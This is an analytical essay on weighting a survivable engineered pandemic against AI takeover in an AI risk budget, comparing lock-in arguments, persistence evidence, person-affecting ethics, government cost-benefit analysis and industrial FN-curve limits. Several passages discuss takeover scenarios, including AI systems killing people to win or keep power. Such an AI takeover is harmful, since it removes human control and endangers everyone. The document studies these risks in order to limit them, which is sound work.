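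The forum commenter who objected that MacAskill and Assadi attack too strict a version of Maxipok is Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose remarks appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He also suspected that most harmful lock-ins would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and so count as existential. (Lock-in is the point at which values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically permanent.)

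If Cotton-Barratt is right, an existential-only budget would include most of the lasting damage that matters. An assessor still could not ignore the pandemic. If it has a 5% chance of happening and would make a ruinous lock-in one percentage point more likely, it adds 0.05 percentage points of existential risk, which an existential-only budget should include. Cotton-Barratt and his opponents would disagree about how severe the typical lock-in is, but either way an assessor needs to know whether mass death could lead to one.

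### How mass death could lead to lock-in

*Beyond Existential Risk* does not settle whether a survivable catastrophe could change the long-run future. MacAskill and Assadi list several events that might affect the future indefinitely, including the choice of values for the first human-level AI systems, the design of the first world government, the division of resources in space, and whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic. No pandemic or war is on the list, so a mass-casualty disaster would probably have to affect the long-run future by influencing one of these other events.

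Their own example suggests how this could happen. Governments are unlikely to give up their independence to remove a 1% risk that most voters have never thought about, but they might after an engineered pandemic had killed 500 million people. They would then have excellent reasons to monitor laboratories, travellers and private messages, and frightened citizens could reasonably accept it. The arrangement could be sensible for the first few years and become a disaster only if nobody could ever end it.

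In the GiveWell post, Beckstead describes a slower way a catastrophe could change the long-run future, through culture and the balance of power. If it hit open societies hardest, authoritarian governments would gain relative influence. Tolerance and democracy may also depend on the same habits as science, which would make them just as easy to lose. Some societies reinforce openness and equality, but others might reinforce the opposite, and one set of values could spread everywhere as culture becomes more global. Beckstead thinks such a civilisation might reach technological maturity and settle the stars, but still fall short of what humanity could have achieved.

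Whether survivors would return to the old path depends partly on how inevitable that path was. Beckstead put this question to historians, and they disagreed. David Christian noted that four parts of the world with little contact (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) had developed along similar lines at different speeds. Joel Mokyr argued that modern technology needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without it other countries would never have invented computers or antibiotics. Christian's comparison gives some reason to expect that survivors would redevelop technology, but much less reason to expect that they would again abolish slavery or secure women's rights. Beckstead guesses that scholars agree even less about what causes social progress.

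Beckstead regards present conditions as favourable by historical standards, which is another reason to expect a disaster to make institutions worse rather than better. Some people he has talked to disagree, because modern civilisation damages the environment, treats animals badly and has destroyed many traditional cultures. He accepts that these are real problems but thinks people could correct many of them with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause.

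Throughout history, harsh governments have fallen as rulers died, successors wanted different things, and foreign armies invaded. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any mental task, could remove all of these sources of change. A dominant government could train such a system to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It could then build police and military robots that obeyed this constitution, and store copies of the system in many places. If later versions learned enough to raise doubts about their loyalty, the government could reload the original and compare them with it. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

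Rulers might also extend their own lives indefinitely or leave power to digital copies of themselves. They could design citizens who agreed with them, so a permanent dictatorship would not need secret police or surveillance.

A government wouldn't need all of this technology when it first took emergency powers. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty. Germany shows how the early stages can work. In 1933 its parliament let Hitler's government make laws without it for four years, and the government kept extending this power until 1945. The arrangement ended because foreign armies defeated Germany, but a world government would face no foreign armies.

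Cotton-Barratt thinks that if power does become concentrated, how the people in charge prefer to work out what to do matters a great deal, as does whether they would use new technology to become wiser. A disaster could change both by changing who holds office. Voters who have lost relatives to a pandemic may choose leaders who promise security, and those leaders may be less inclined to question their own judgement or give power back. But voters might equally choose cautious leaders with a good record in public health, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

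### The case that the effects would fade

*Against Maxipok* defines "persistence skepticism" as the view that the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships eventually fade. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument in *The scope of longtermism*. If the probability of long-term effects falls faster than their value rises as they get larger, large effects add little to the expected value of an action.

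Thorstad gives the example of an action whose long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equivalent to saving ten lives. The chance of an effect larger than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomically large effects are too improbable to influence the average. He does not claim that every action follows this curve, and he accepts that extinction may be an exception. He discusses the Space Guard Survey, which spent $70 million to map about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He thinks people who claim that other kinds of action have enormous long-term value should show why the effects would last.

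A pandemic that killed 500 million people would be nothing like an ordinary action, so we can learn little about it from a bell curve measured in tens of lives. But Thorstad is right to ask for a mechanism, because we can't infer a permanent effect from the number of deaths alone.

The world wars show that great disasters can redistribute power for generations. The First World War helped the Bolsheviks take control of Russia, and the state they founded lasted until 1991. Korea has been divided since the end of the Second World War, and the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council still hold the seats they gained in the 1945 settlement. Yet West Germany and Japan became democracies within a few years of their defeat. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead says the wars mostly don't seem to have endangered the progress of civilisation, although the Second could arguably have ended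 less favourably, with serious consequences for social progress.

The direction of these changes depended on who won, which nobody could have inferred from the death toll. A severity weight averages over possible outcomes, so if a disaster is as likely to make the future 5% better as 5% worse, its expected trajectory impact is zero. MacAskill therefore requires that the event could easily have gone another way, that its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that they predictably change the expected value of the future. The world wars clearly meet the first condition, but a century of consequences is not enough to show that they meet the other two.

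Economists and political scientists have looked for older effects. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines the subject as causal effects that last a decade or more and explain differences between places. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, re-analysed seven papers on how the events and values of earlier generations affected their descendants. He found moderate evidence of long-term effects that parents pass on to their children. He estimates that a one-standard-deviation difference in a past event typically causes about 11% of the variation in later outcomes. He could not tell whether such effects usually shrink, stay the same or grow over time, which is the most important thing to know when projecting them into the distant future.

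Some of the best-known results may be wrong. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* reports statistical and historical errors in two prominent studies that traced the rise of the Nazi party to distant cultural roots. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, describe common pitfalls in the field's leading studies, though they also credit the field with profound insights. Even reliable studies would not show how an event affected the whole world, because they compare places with one another. If a war permanently moved wealth from one region to its neighbour, researchers would find a strong lasting effect, but the world might be no worse off.

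Violence can permanently remove a set of values. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A crusade from 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe and has not come back. But it would be very hard to say whether its absence has made the world better or worse, let alone by how much.

The historical record also comes from a period in which no one could make institutions permanent. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in a single slot. To change the long-run future, a disaster's effects would need to last only until lock-in, the point at which institutions become permanent.

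The sooner lock-in follows a disaster, the more of the disaster's effect could become permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect on the world's institutions halves every 50 years. After a thousand years, about a millionth of it remains, and the sceptics are right. If lock-in happens after 200 years, about 6% remains to become permanent, and if it happens after only 20 years, about 76% does. In 2025 MacAskill cited a Metaculus forecast that gave artificial general intelligence a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. Anyone who accepts a date like that, and thinks lock-in could soon follow, has reason to worry more about a pandemic in the next ten years than about an equally deadly one in the Middle Ages.

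The likelihood of lock-in is a matter of judgement. MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least as likely this century as extinction. In his own essay, MacAskill suggests that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Neither estimate is derived from data. An AI enforcer also might not keep a constitution fixed, because it would have to apply old words to situations their authors never imagined. Consulting the original version would not help much if that version had no answer either.

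In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson says he thinks MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its wishes, or competition among many groups might gradually select whichever values spread best. A disaster could easily affect who takes over, but it would matter much less under competition, because the same values would tend to win whatever had happened centuries earlier. An assessor should therefore focus most on disasters that make central control more likely, and an engineered pandemic is probably one of them.

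Grilo's point that another intelligent species might replace us also affects these weights. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not if most other mammals survived. If no species replaced us, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. Preventing human extinction might then be worth, for example, 75% less than people usually assume. Severity weights are relative to extinction, so a permanent 1% loss would have a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.01. The weight of an AI takeover would rise too, because the AI systems could keep any successors out. The pandemic would therefore matter more relative to extinction, but not relative to a takeover.

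### Putting a figure on the change

To include a trajectory change in the example budget, an assessor would have to guess at every step leading to it. Suppose the pandemic makes it ten percentage points more likely that the leading AI power is under emergency rule when lock-in becomes possible. Suppose such a government has a 20% chance of making its rule permanent, a normal government has no chance of doing so, and permanent emergency rule would make the future 30% worse. These figures are all invented. The result is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, which adds 0.03 points to the pandemic's entry, about as much as a 1% chance of collapse would add.

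Doubling all three guesses would raise the addition to 0.24 points. The addition would fall to zero if the pandemic were just as likely to lead to better institutions as to worse ones. The 20% guess has the least support of the three, because no government has ever had the technology to make its rule permanent.

If permanent emergency rule destroyed 30% of the future's value, existential-only counting would leave out the whole amount. If it destroyed 90%, as Cotton-Barratt's view suggests, the addition would be 0.09 points, and an existential-only budget should count it too. Either way, an assessor whose budget already has an entry for a world dictatorship, as in case (d), should check that it doesn't count the same regime twice.

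## Counting deaths for their own sake

The pandemic adds less than 0.1 points to the example budget through its combined effects on collapse, war and lock-in, and nothing for the 500 million deaths themselves. Most people would say those deaths are terrible whatever happens to civilisation afterwards.

The simplest way to include the victims is to count expected deaths. The pandemic entry is then 25 million expected deaths, compared with 82 million for a 1% chance of a takeover that kills all 8.2 billion people. The pandemic's severity weight becomes the share of humanity it kills, about 0.06, whether or not the survivors recover. Its entry is therefore 0.30 points, more than three times what its long-run effects added.

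If careless releases raised the chance of the pandemic to 20%, the pandemic would account for 100 million expected deaths, more than the takeover. A company that accepted this increase to cut takeover risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths and add 75 million.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

The figure of 82 million assumes that a takeover kills everyone, which it might not. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. AI systems that expanded their industry without limit might boil the oceans, killing people as a side effect. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference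 for sparing us might be enough. They might also kill people to win power or hold on to it.

A commenter on the notes put the chance that the AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely. The notes carry a warning that they are low-effort and very speculative. If the estimate of half is right, the takeover entry falls to 41 million expected deaths, and the pandemic's 25 million is no longer small by comparison.

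If only deaths count, a takeover that killed nobody would score zero even if humanity never regained control, and so would a bloodless world dictatorship, however long it lasted. The forum post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* makes this point against people who defend work on existential risk by appealing only to those now alive. The prospect of eight billion deaths is an excellent reason to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a lock-in that kills no one.

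Commenters on the post replied that living people would suffer badly from some of these outcomes, such as a permanent loss of technology, and that many precautions make sense to anyone who cares about their grandchildren. They are right that deaths are only part of what living people stand to lose. If a bloodless takeover made the rest of everyone's life half as good (an invented figure), a 1% chance of it would be about as bad for living people as 41 million expected deaths. But this broader measure still counts only people alive today, so it leaves out everyone born later under the AI systems' control.

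### Reasons to focus on people now alive

Some people focus on the living because they hold a person-affecting view. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in an abstract published by the Global Priorities Institute, writes that on such views we may create people who would have good lives but are not required to, other things being equal. On such a view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who die, and the absence of later generations adds little or nothing.

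Thornley argues against every version of this view. One well-known difficulty is that a large disaster changes which people are born, so almost everyone alive two centuries after the pandemic would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, then on a strict person-affecting view, harsher governments would not have made any of them worse off. Most trajectory changes would therefore not count, and neither would most of the loss from extinction.

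Other people accept that future lives have value but think our duties to create or protect them are limited. Thorstad (2023) lists several ways to defend this view in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. We might discount the well-being of future people, or put urgent present duties first, such as making amends for past wrongs. We might also refuse to let a very small chance of an enormous benefit decide what we do. He warns that these positions are hard to maintain if the stakes really are as large as longtermists say. For example, by one estimate, early work on detecting asteroids saved future lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each, and it isn't obvious that anyone should refuse to save lives at that price.

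One can also doubt that the future will be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because of the suffering in human lives, and Todd May takes the idea seriously because of what people do to animals. If someone expects the good and bad in the future to roughly cancel out, the deaths are the main harm left to count.

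Not all of these positions imply a weight of exactly 0.06. Mogensen mentions philosophers who think humanity itself is worth conserving, as an existing thing of value. They could regard extinction as much worse than the sum of its deaths, even without counting possible people, and so give the pandemic a lower weight.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already put a value on preventing deaths when they regulate roads and pollution. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democracies should use the same method for catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of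 dying in one of these disasters in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme of measures such as prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the programme would save about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

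The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it seems plausible, but nobody can test it. The other inputs are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

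The pandemic in case (b) is too small to meet their definition, but the method works for it too. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, cutting the pandemic's chance by 0.1 percentage points would save about 20,000 American lives in expectation. On the same cautious assumptions, that is worth about $72 billion. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that preventing pandemics the size of Covid, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion, would be enough to justify their pandemic measures, even if nothing worse could happen.

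Shulman and Thornley argue against a longtermist policy because it would demand too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept almost any sacrifice to reduce existential risk slightly. It might have to build sealed underground colonies and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not keep such a government in office. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

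In their example of diminishing returns, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25.

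The two policies would still differ over nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a much higher priority for a government that counts deaths than for one that counts only existential failures. The policies would also differ over refuges that help a few survivors rebuild, because these save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend on refuges what citizens are willing to give for the sake of future people. If each American gave $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

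This is a strong argument for counting mass death in a risk budget, at least if a democratic government sets the ceiling. The dollar values are less suitable for this than expected deaths, which count every death equally. The dollar values depend on what people can afford to pay for safety, so a death in a poor country would count for less than one in a rich country.

### AI risk to people now alive

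In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone and gives future generations no weight. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of this risk. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of national output on reducing the risk each year for those ten years.

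Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the average was 8.1%. About a third gave zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Counting as many future people as are alive now, each with twice as much to lose, raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. Selfish concern alone therefore justifies more than half as much spending as this modest altruism would.

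*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of the paper, points out that the method treats the cost of extinction as the sum of the costs of individual deaths. Governments do not act as if they believed this. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence for a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000, over ten years, in the chance of a strike that would wipe out its population. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the corresponding figure in Jones's model. People may care less about extinction than the sum implies, but they may also misjudge small probabilities, and countries may hope that others will pay. The low spending is therefore weak evidence that the deaths matter less.

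Counting only living people can also make a high risk from AI look acceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. If it cured ageing, they might have about 1,400. Where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy if

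(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The only options in this simple model are building superintelligence now and never building it. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the value of future generations for later work. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, still reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

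An average of this kind can also rise under a policy that almost nobody would call an improvement. Killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. The result also depends heavily on longer lives. The 0.28% limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* is hundreds of times stricter. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

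Bostrom's argument could support a higher ceiling for takeover risk, but it does not change the pandemic's weight relative to extinction, which stays at about 0.06. If successful AI would give everyone centuries of extra life, each victim of the pandemic loses the chance of those centuries, just as each victim of a takeover does. The benefits of AI also do not justify a pandemic that developers could prevent while still delivering most of those benefits.

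### The loss of future generations

A longtermist can agree that every death matters and still reply that direct deaths are a tiny loss compared with the loss of humanity's future. On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth, a 1% chance of extinction loses 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation, four million times the pandemic's 25 million deaths. If only its direct deaths counted, the pandemic would have a weight of 0.00000005.

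This is the astronomical waste argument again, and it has extreme implications for a budget. If the pandemic had no long-run effects, a company could accept a 100% chance of it in exchange for cutting takeover risk from 1% to 0.999995%.

Thorstad denies that so much depends on surviving the present century. *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% and humanity survives this century, it will last four more on average, so survival is worth five centuries. Removing this century's risk gains 20% of that, or one century. If the risk is 1%, survival is worth 100 centuries, but removing the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again one century.

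With a persistent risk of 20%, the pandemic's direct deaths matter again. If each later century held ten billion lives (an invented figure), extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive and prevent about 40 billion later lives. The pandemic would have a weight of about 0.01 and take up 0.05 points.

Thorstad adds that the long time spans make some reductions in risk look smaller than they are. Bostrom values a cut of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives, assuming that it raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by that much. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15 to 20% per century, and people today have little control over the distant future.

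His reworking of a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie shows how much this can matter. They considered spending $250 billion to cut existential risk from biology by 1%, and their most favourable estimate of the cost was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Including a total existential risk of 20% per century raises that cost to $50. If the spending reduces risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities.

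The future could still be enormous if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates in *High risk, low reward* that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, but less than half a century if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. He doubts that the risk will fall that far that soon, because later technologies will probably be even more powerful. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the danger, which is a large omission in an argument about AI.

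A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, focuses on this gap. Nuclear war can happen in any year, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once. A well-behaved superintelligence might then protect people from most other threats. The reply suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-run survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

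The exact percentage matters little for the pandemic's weight. If survival brings a 5% chance of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the expected loss from extinction is still 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and the pandemic's direct deaths have a weight of about one in a million. At 0.5%, the weight is one in 100,000. Thorstad's objections show that a huge future is far from guaranteed, but if we simply multiply probabilities by numbers of lives, even a modest chance of such a future makes the direct deaths negligible.

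### Giving both outlooks some weight

Many people find both outlooks partly convincing, and their preference can depend on what they have just been thinking about. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

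Suppose an assessor gives 20% credence to the view that only deaths among the living count, and 80% to the view that only existential catastrophe counts. If she treats a lethal takeover as equally bad on both views, the pandemic's weight is 20% of its 0.06 weight on the first view, or about 0.012, and its entry is 0.06 points. With equal credence in both views, the entry is 0.15 points. The entry would be zero only if she were certain that the first view was wrong.

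She might instead treat one death as equally bad on both outlooks. Extinction then means losing 8.2 billion lives on one and about 10<sup>16</sup> on the other, so the larger number almost entirely determines the result. The pandemic's deaths have a weight of about 0.00000006, which is far too small to affect a budget. Even if she gave the far-future outlook only 1% credence, the weight would be only about 0.000005, and the result would hardly change.

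Neither comparison is clearly right. It seems arbitrary to treat extinction as equally bad on both outlooks, since they disagree about how bad it is. But if a death is the common unit, an outlook can dominate the comparison just because more is at stake on it. MacAskill and Assadi objected to this in theories about the best uses of resources. An assessor could avoid choosing a common unit by requiring that a plan be acceptable on each outlook separately. The company that raised the chance of a pandemic to 20% would then fail on expected deaths, and a company that allowed a bloodless takeover would fail on the long-run future.

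The choice matters less to someone who expects the pandemic to do lasting damage. Based on the earlier guesses about collapse, war and emergency rule, the pandemic has a long-run weight of about 0.017. With 20% credence in counting only deaths, its entry is about 0.13 points if we treat extinction as equally bad on both outlooks, and about 0.09 if we treat each death as equally bad.

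## How to enter survivable catastrophes in an AI risk budget

An assessor who has chosen a severity weight for the pandemic still has to decide whether and how to use it. She could add the weighted pandemic risk to the takeover risk and cap the total, or drop the weight and give the pandemic its own limit. The same company can pass under one design and fail under another. In the example budget, the most revealing case is the company that can cut takeover risk from 1% to 0.9% by letting the chance of the pandemic rise from 5% to 20%.

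### One ceiling for everything

An existential-only budget permits this change because the only risk it counts has fallen. Its advantage is that the ceiling has a single meaning. A company can't offset a higher risk of takeover by reducing some other danger, and nobody has to agree on how bad a pandemic is.

With a weighted total, the assessor adds up the weighted entries and compares the sum with one ceiling. The company fails whether the weight is 0.06, which comes from counting deaths alone, or 0.017, which comes from the earlier guesses about collapse, war and emergency rule. Its change would raise the example budget's total from 1.3 to 2.1 points at the first weight, and from about 1.09 to 1.24 points at the second.

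A small disagreement about the weight can still change the verdict. The change removes 0.1 percentage points of takeover risk and makes the pandemic 15 percentage points more likely, so the two effects cancel out at a weight of 0.1 / 15, or about 0.007. An assessor who ignored the victims and expected the pandemic to shock governments into halving takeover risk could arrive at a weight of 0.006, and would approve the change.

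A weighted total also allows trades in the other direction. Suppose the ceiling is 1.3 points and new safeguards cut the chance of the pandemic to 0.1%. At a weight of 0.06, the pandemic's entry falls from 0.3 points to less than 0.01, so the company could let takeover risk rise to about 1.29% without exceeding the ceiling. If the true weight is only 0.017, the safeguards removed less than 0.1 points, but the company would have used them to justify almost 0.3 points of extra takeover risk.

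Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has faced the same problem. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, explains that adding up or comparing unlike risks may require weights that people don't generally agree on. Its examples include the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, and the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. A budget that adds pandemics to AI takeovers needs a weight for irreversible harm to future generations.

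### Separate ceilings and frequency-fatality curves

A regulator could instead cap takeover risk at 1% and the pandemic at 5%, and require companies to meet both limits. The company's change would then fail because its 20% chance of the pandemic exceeds the limit, however much it lowers takeover risk. Nor could a company make up for exceeding the takeover limit by improving protection against pandemics. The assessor would not need a severity weight, but whoever sets the two limits would still have to judge how much rarer the worse disaster should be.

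Industrial regulators make this judgement with frequency-fatality curves, or FN-curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. The curve never rises as *N* increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 50. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart and compares each site's curve with it.

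HSE's basic criterion sets one point on such a line. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE considers the risk intolerable when its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided it was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

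To extend the criterion to larger and smaller accidents, a regulator has to choose a slope. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for a limit line. The yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people must be no higher than

*C* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *C* sets the height of the line and *α* its steepness. If *α* is 1, the line is risk neutral, and an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. If *α* is 2, the line is risk averse, and the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare.

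The Netherlands uses a *C* of 0.001 and an *α* of 2 for individual industrial facilities. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) describes a European consensus around the same figures. British officials assumed the gentler slope, an *α* of 1, in HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards. They drew the line through the 50-death criterion, which makes *C* 0.01.

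| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Neither country treats its line as an automatic pass or fail. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be used with common sense. Dutch authorities may accept a facility above the line if they give reasons, and they must also justify accepting one below it.

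The case for the steeper slope is that the public seems to mind a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand separate deaths on the roads. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE mentioned research that questioned giving extra weight to deaths in a single accident, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. If extinction is so much worse because later generations are lost, as Parfit argued, the limit should follow neither slope, but fall gradually as deaths increase and then drop sharply near the point where humanity could no longer recover.

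By these slopes, the example budget looks surprisingly lenient on takeovers. If a takeover would kill everyone and the two disasters never happen together, the budget allows a 6% chance of at least 500 million deaths and a 1% chance of extinction. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, about 16 times as many, so a risk-neutral line that allowed the 6% would allow only a 0.37% chance of extinction. A line with the Dutch slope would allow about 0.02%. But a regulator who was confident in the 1% could use the same risk-neutral slope to justify a 16% chance of at least 500 million deaths, so we can't tell from a slope alone which figure is wrong.

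Extending the British line itself to 500 million deaths would give a limit of one in 50 billion a year. The example budget's 5% per decade is roughly 250 million times as high. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam bursts or stadium crushes, so this calculation doesn't establish the correct limit for AI. It does show that a tolerance of a few per cent is far above anything regulators accept for chemical plants.

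A limit on each site also does not limit the total from all sites, so an advisory committee on Dutch flood defences proposed a national ceiling. It applied to expected deaths per year plus three times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the number of deaths could vary. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both amount to 0.01 expected deaths, but the committee's measure gives about 0.3 for the first and 3 for the second, because the second outcome varies much more.

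The committee's method then divides the national allowance among independent sites. Doubling the number of sites halves each site's *C*. With 1,000 sites and the committee's suggested settings, the formula gives the same 0.001 that is applied to Dutch chemical plants. An AI regulator would have to divide its allowance in a similar way. If five companies shared a 1% ceiling on takeover risk equally, each would get about 0.2%.

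The biggest limitation of FN-curves for AI is that, like any count of deaths, they leave out a takeover that kills no one. A budget with separate ceilings therefore needs one for the permanent loss of human control, regardless of how many people die, in addition to any limit on deaths.

### A fixed ceiling with lesser harms minimised beneath it

An AI risk budget could also be modelled on HSE's wider approach. The agency regards a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Below that limit, a company may run the risk but has to keep it as low as reasonably practicable. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and HSE considers risks below about 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable.

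An AI budget could cap takeover risk at 1% and require companies to make the pandemic as unlikely as is "reasonably practicable". That standard is stricter than it sounds, because under the withdrawn guidance a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate.

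On those figures, a measure that cut the chance of the pandemic by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 50,000 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth £82.5 billion, so the company might have to adopt the measure even if it cost ten times as much, £825 billion. A regulator who enforced this rule could demand almost any safeguard that worked, including a decision not to release a model.

This design rejects the company's change, because takeover risk is already within the ceiling and the company could easily avoid making the pandemic more likely. The result would be different for a company whose takeover risk started at 1.1% and could reach 1% only if the chance of the pandemic rose to 20%. To go ahead under the fixed ceiling, that company would have to accept 75 million more expected deaths to reduce takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under separate ceilings, it would have to stop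 until it could meet both limits.

Severity weights are also useful once a company is below the ceiling. If it has to keep reducing both takeover risk and pandemic risk, as HSE's approach implies, it needs some way to divide its safety budget between them. But the weights then only guide spending, so a mistake in them cannot excuse a breach of the takeover limit. Rough weights are therefore much less dangerous here than in a single total.

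| Design | Pandemic falls to 0.1% | Pandemic rises to 20% | Takeover falls to 0.9% and pandemic rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-only | Total stays at 1% | Total stays at 1% | Passes at 0.9% |
| Weighted total, ceiling of 1.3 points, weight of 0.06 | Total falls to about 1.01 | Fails at 2.2 | Fails at 2.1 |
| Separate ceilings of 1% and 5% | Well within both | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed takeover ceiling, pandemic minimised | Required if reasonably practicable | Fails if reasonably avoidable | Fails if reasonably avoidable |

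### Counting the same harm twice

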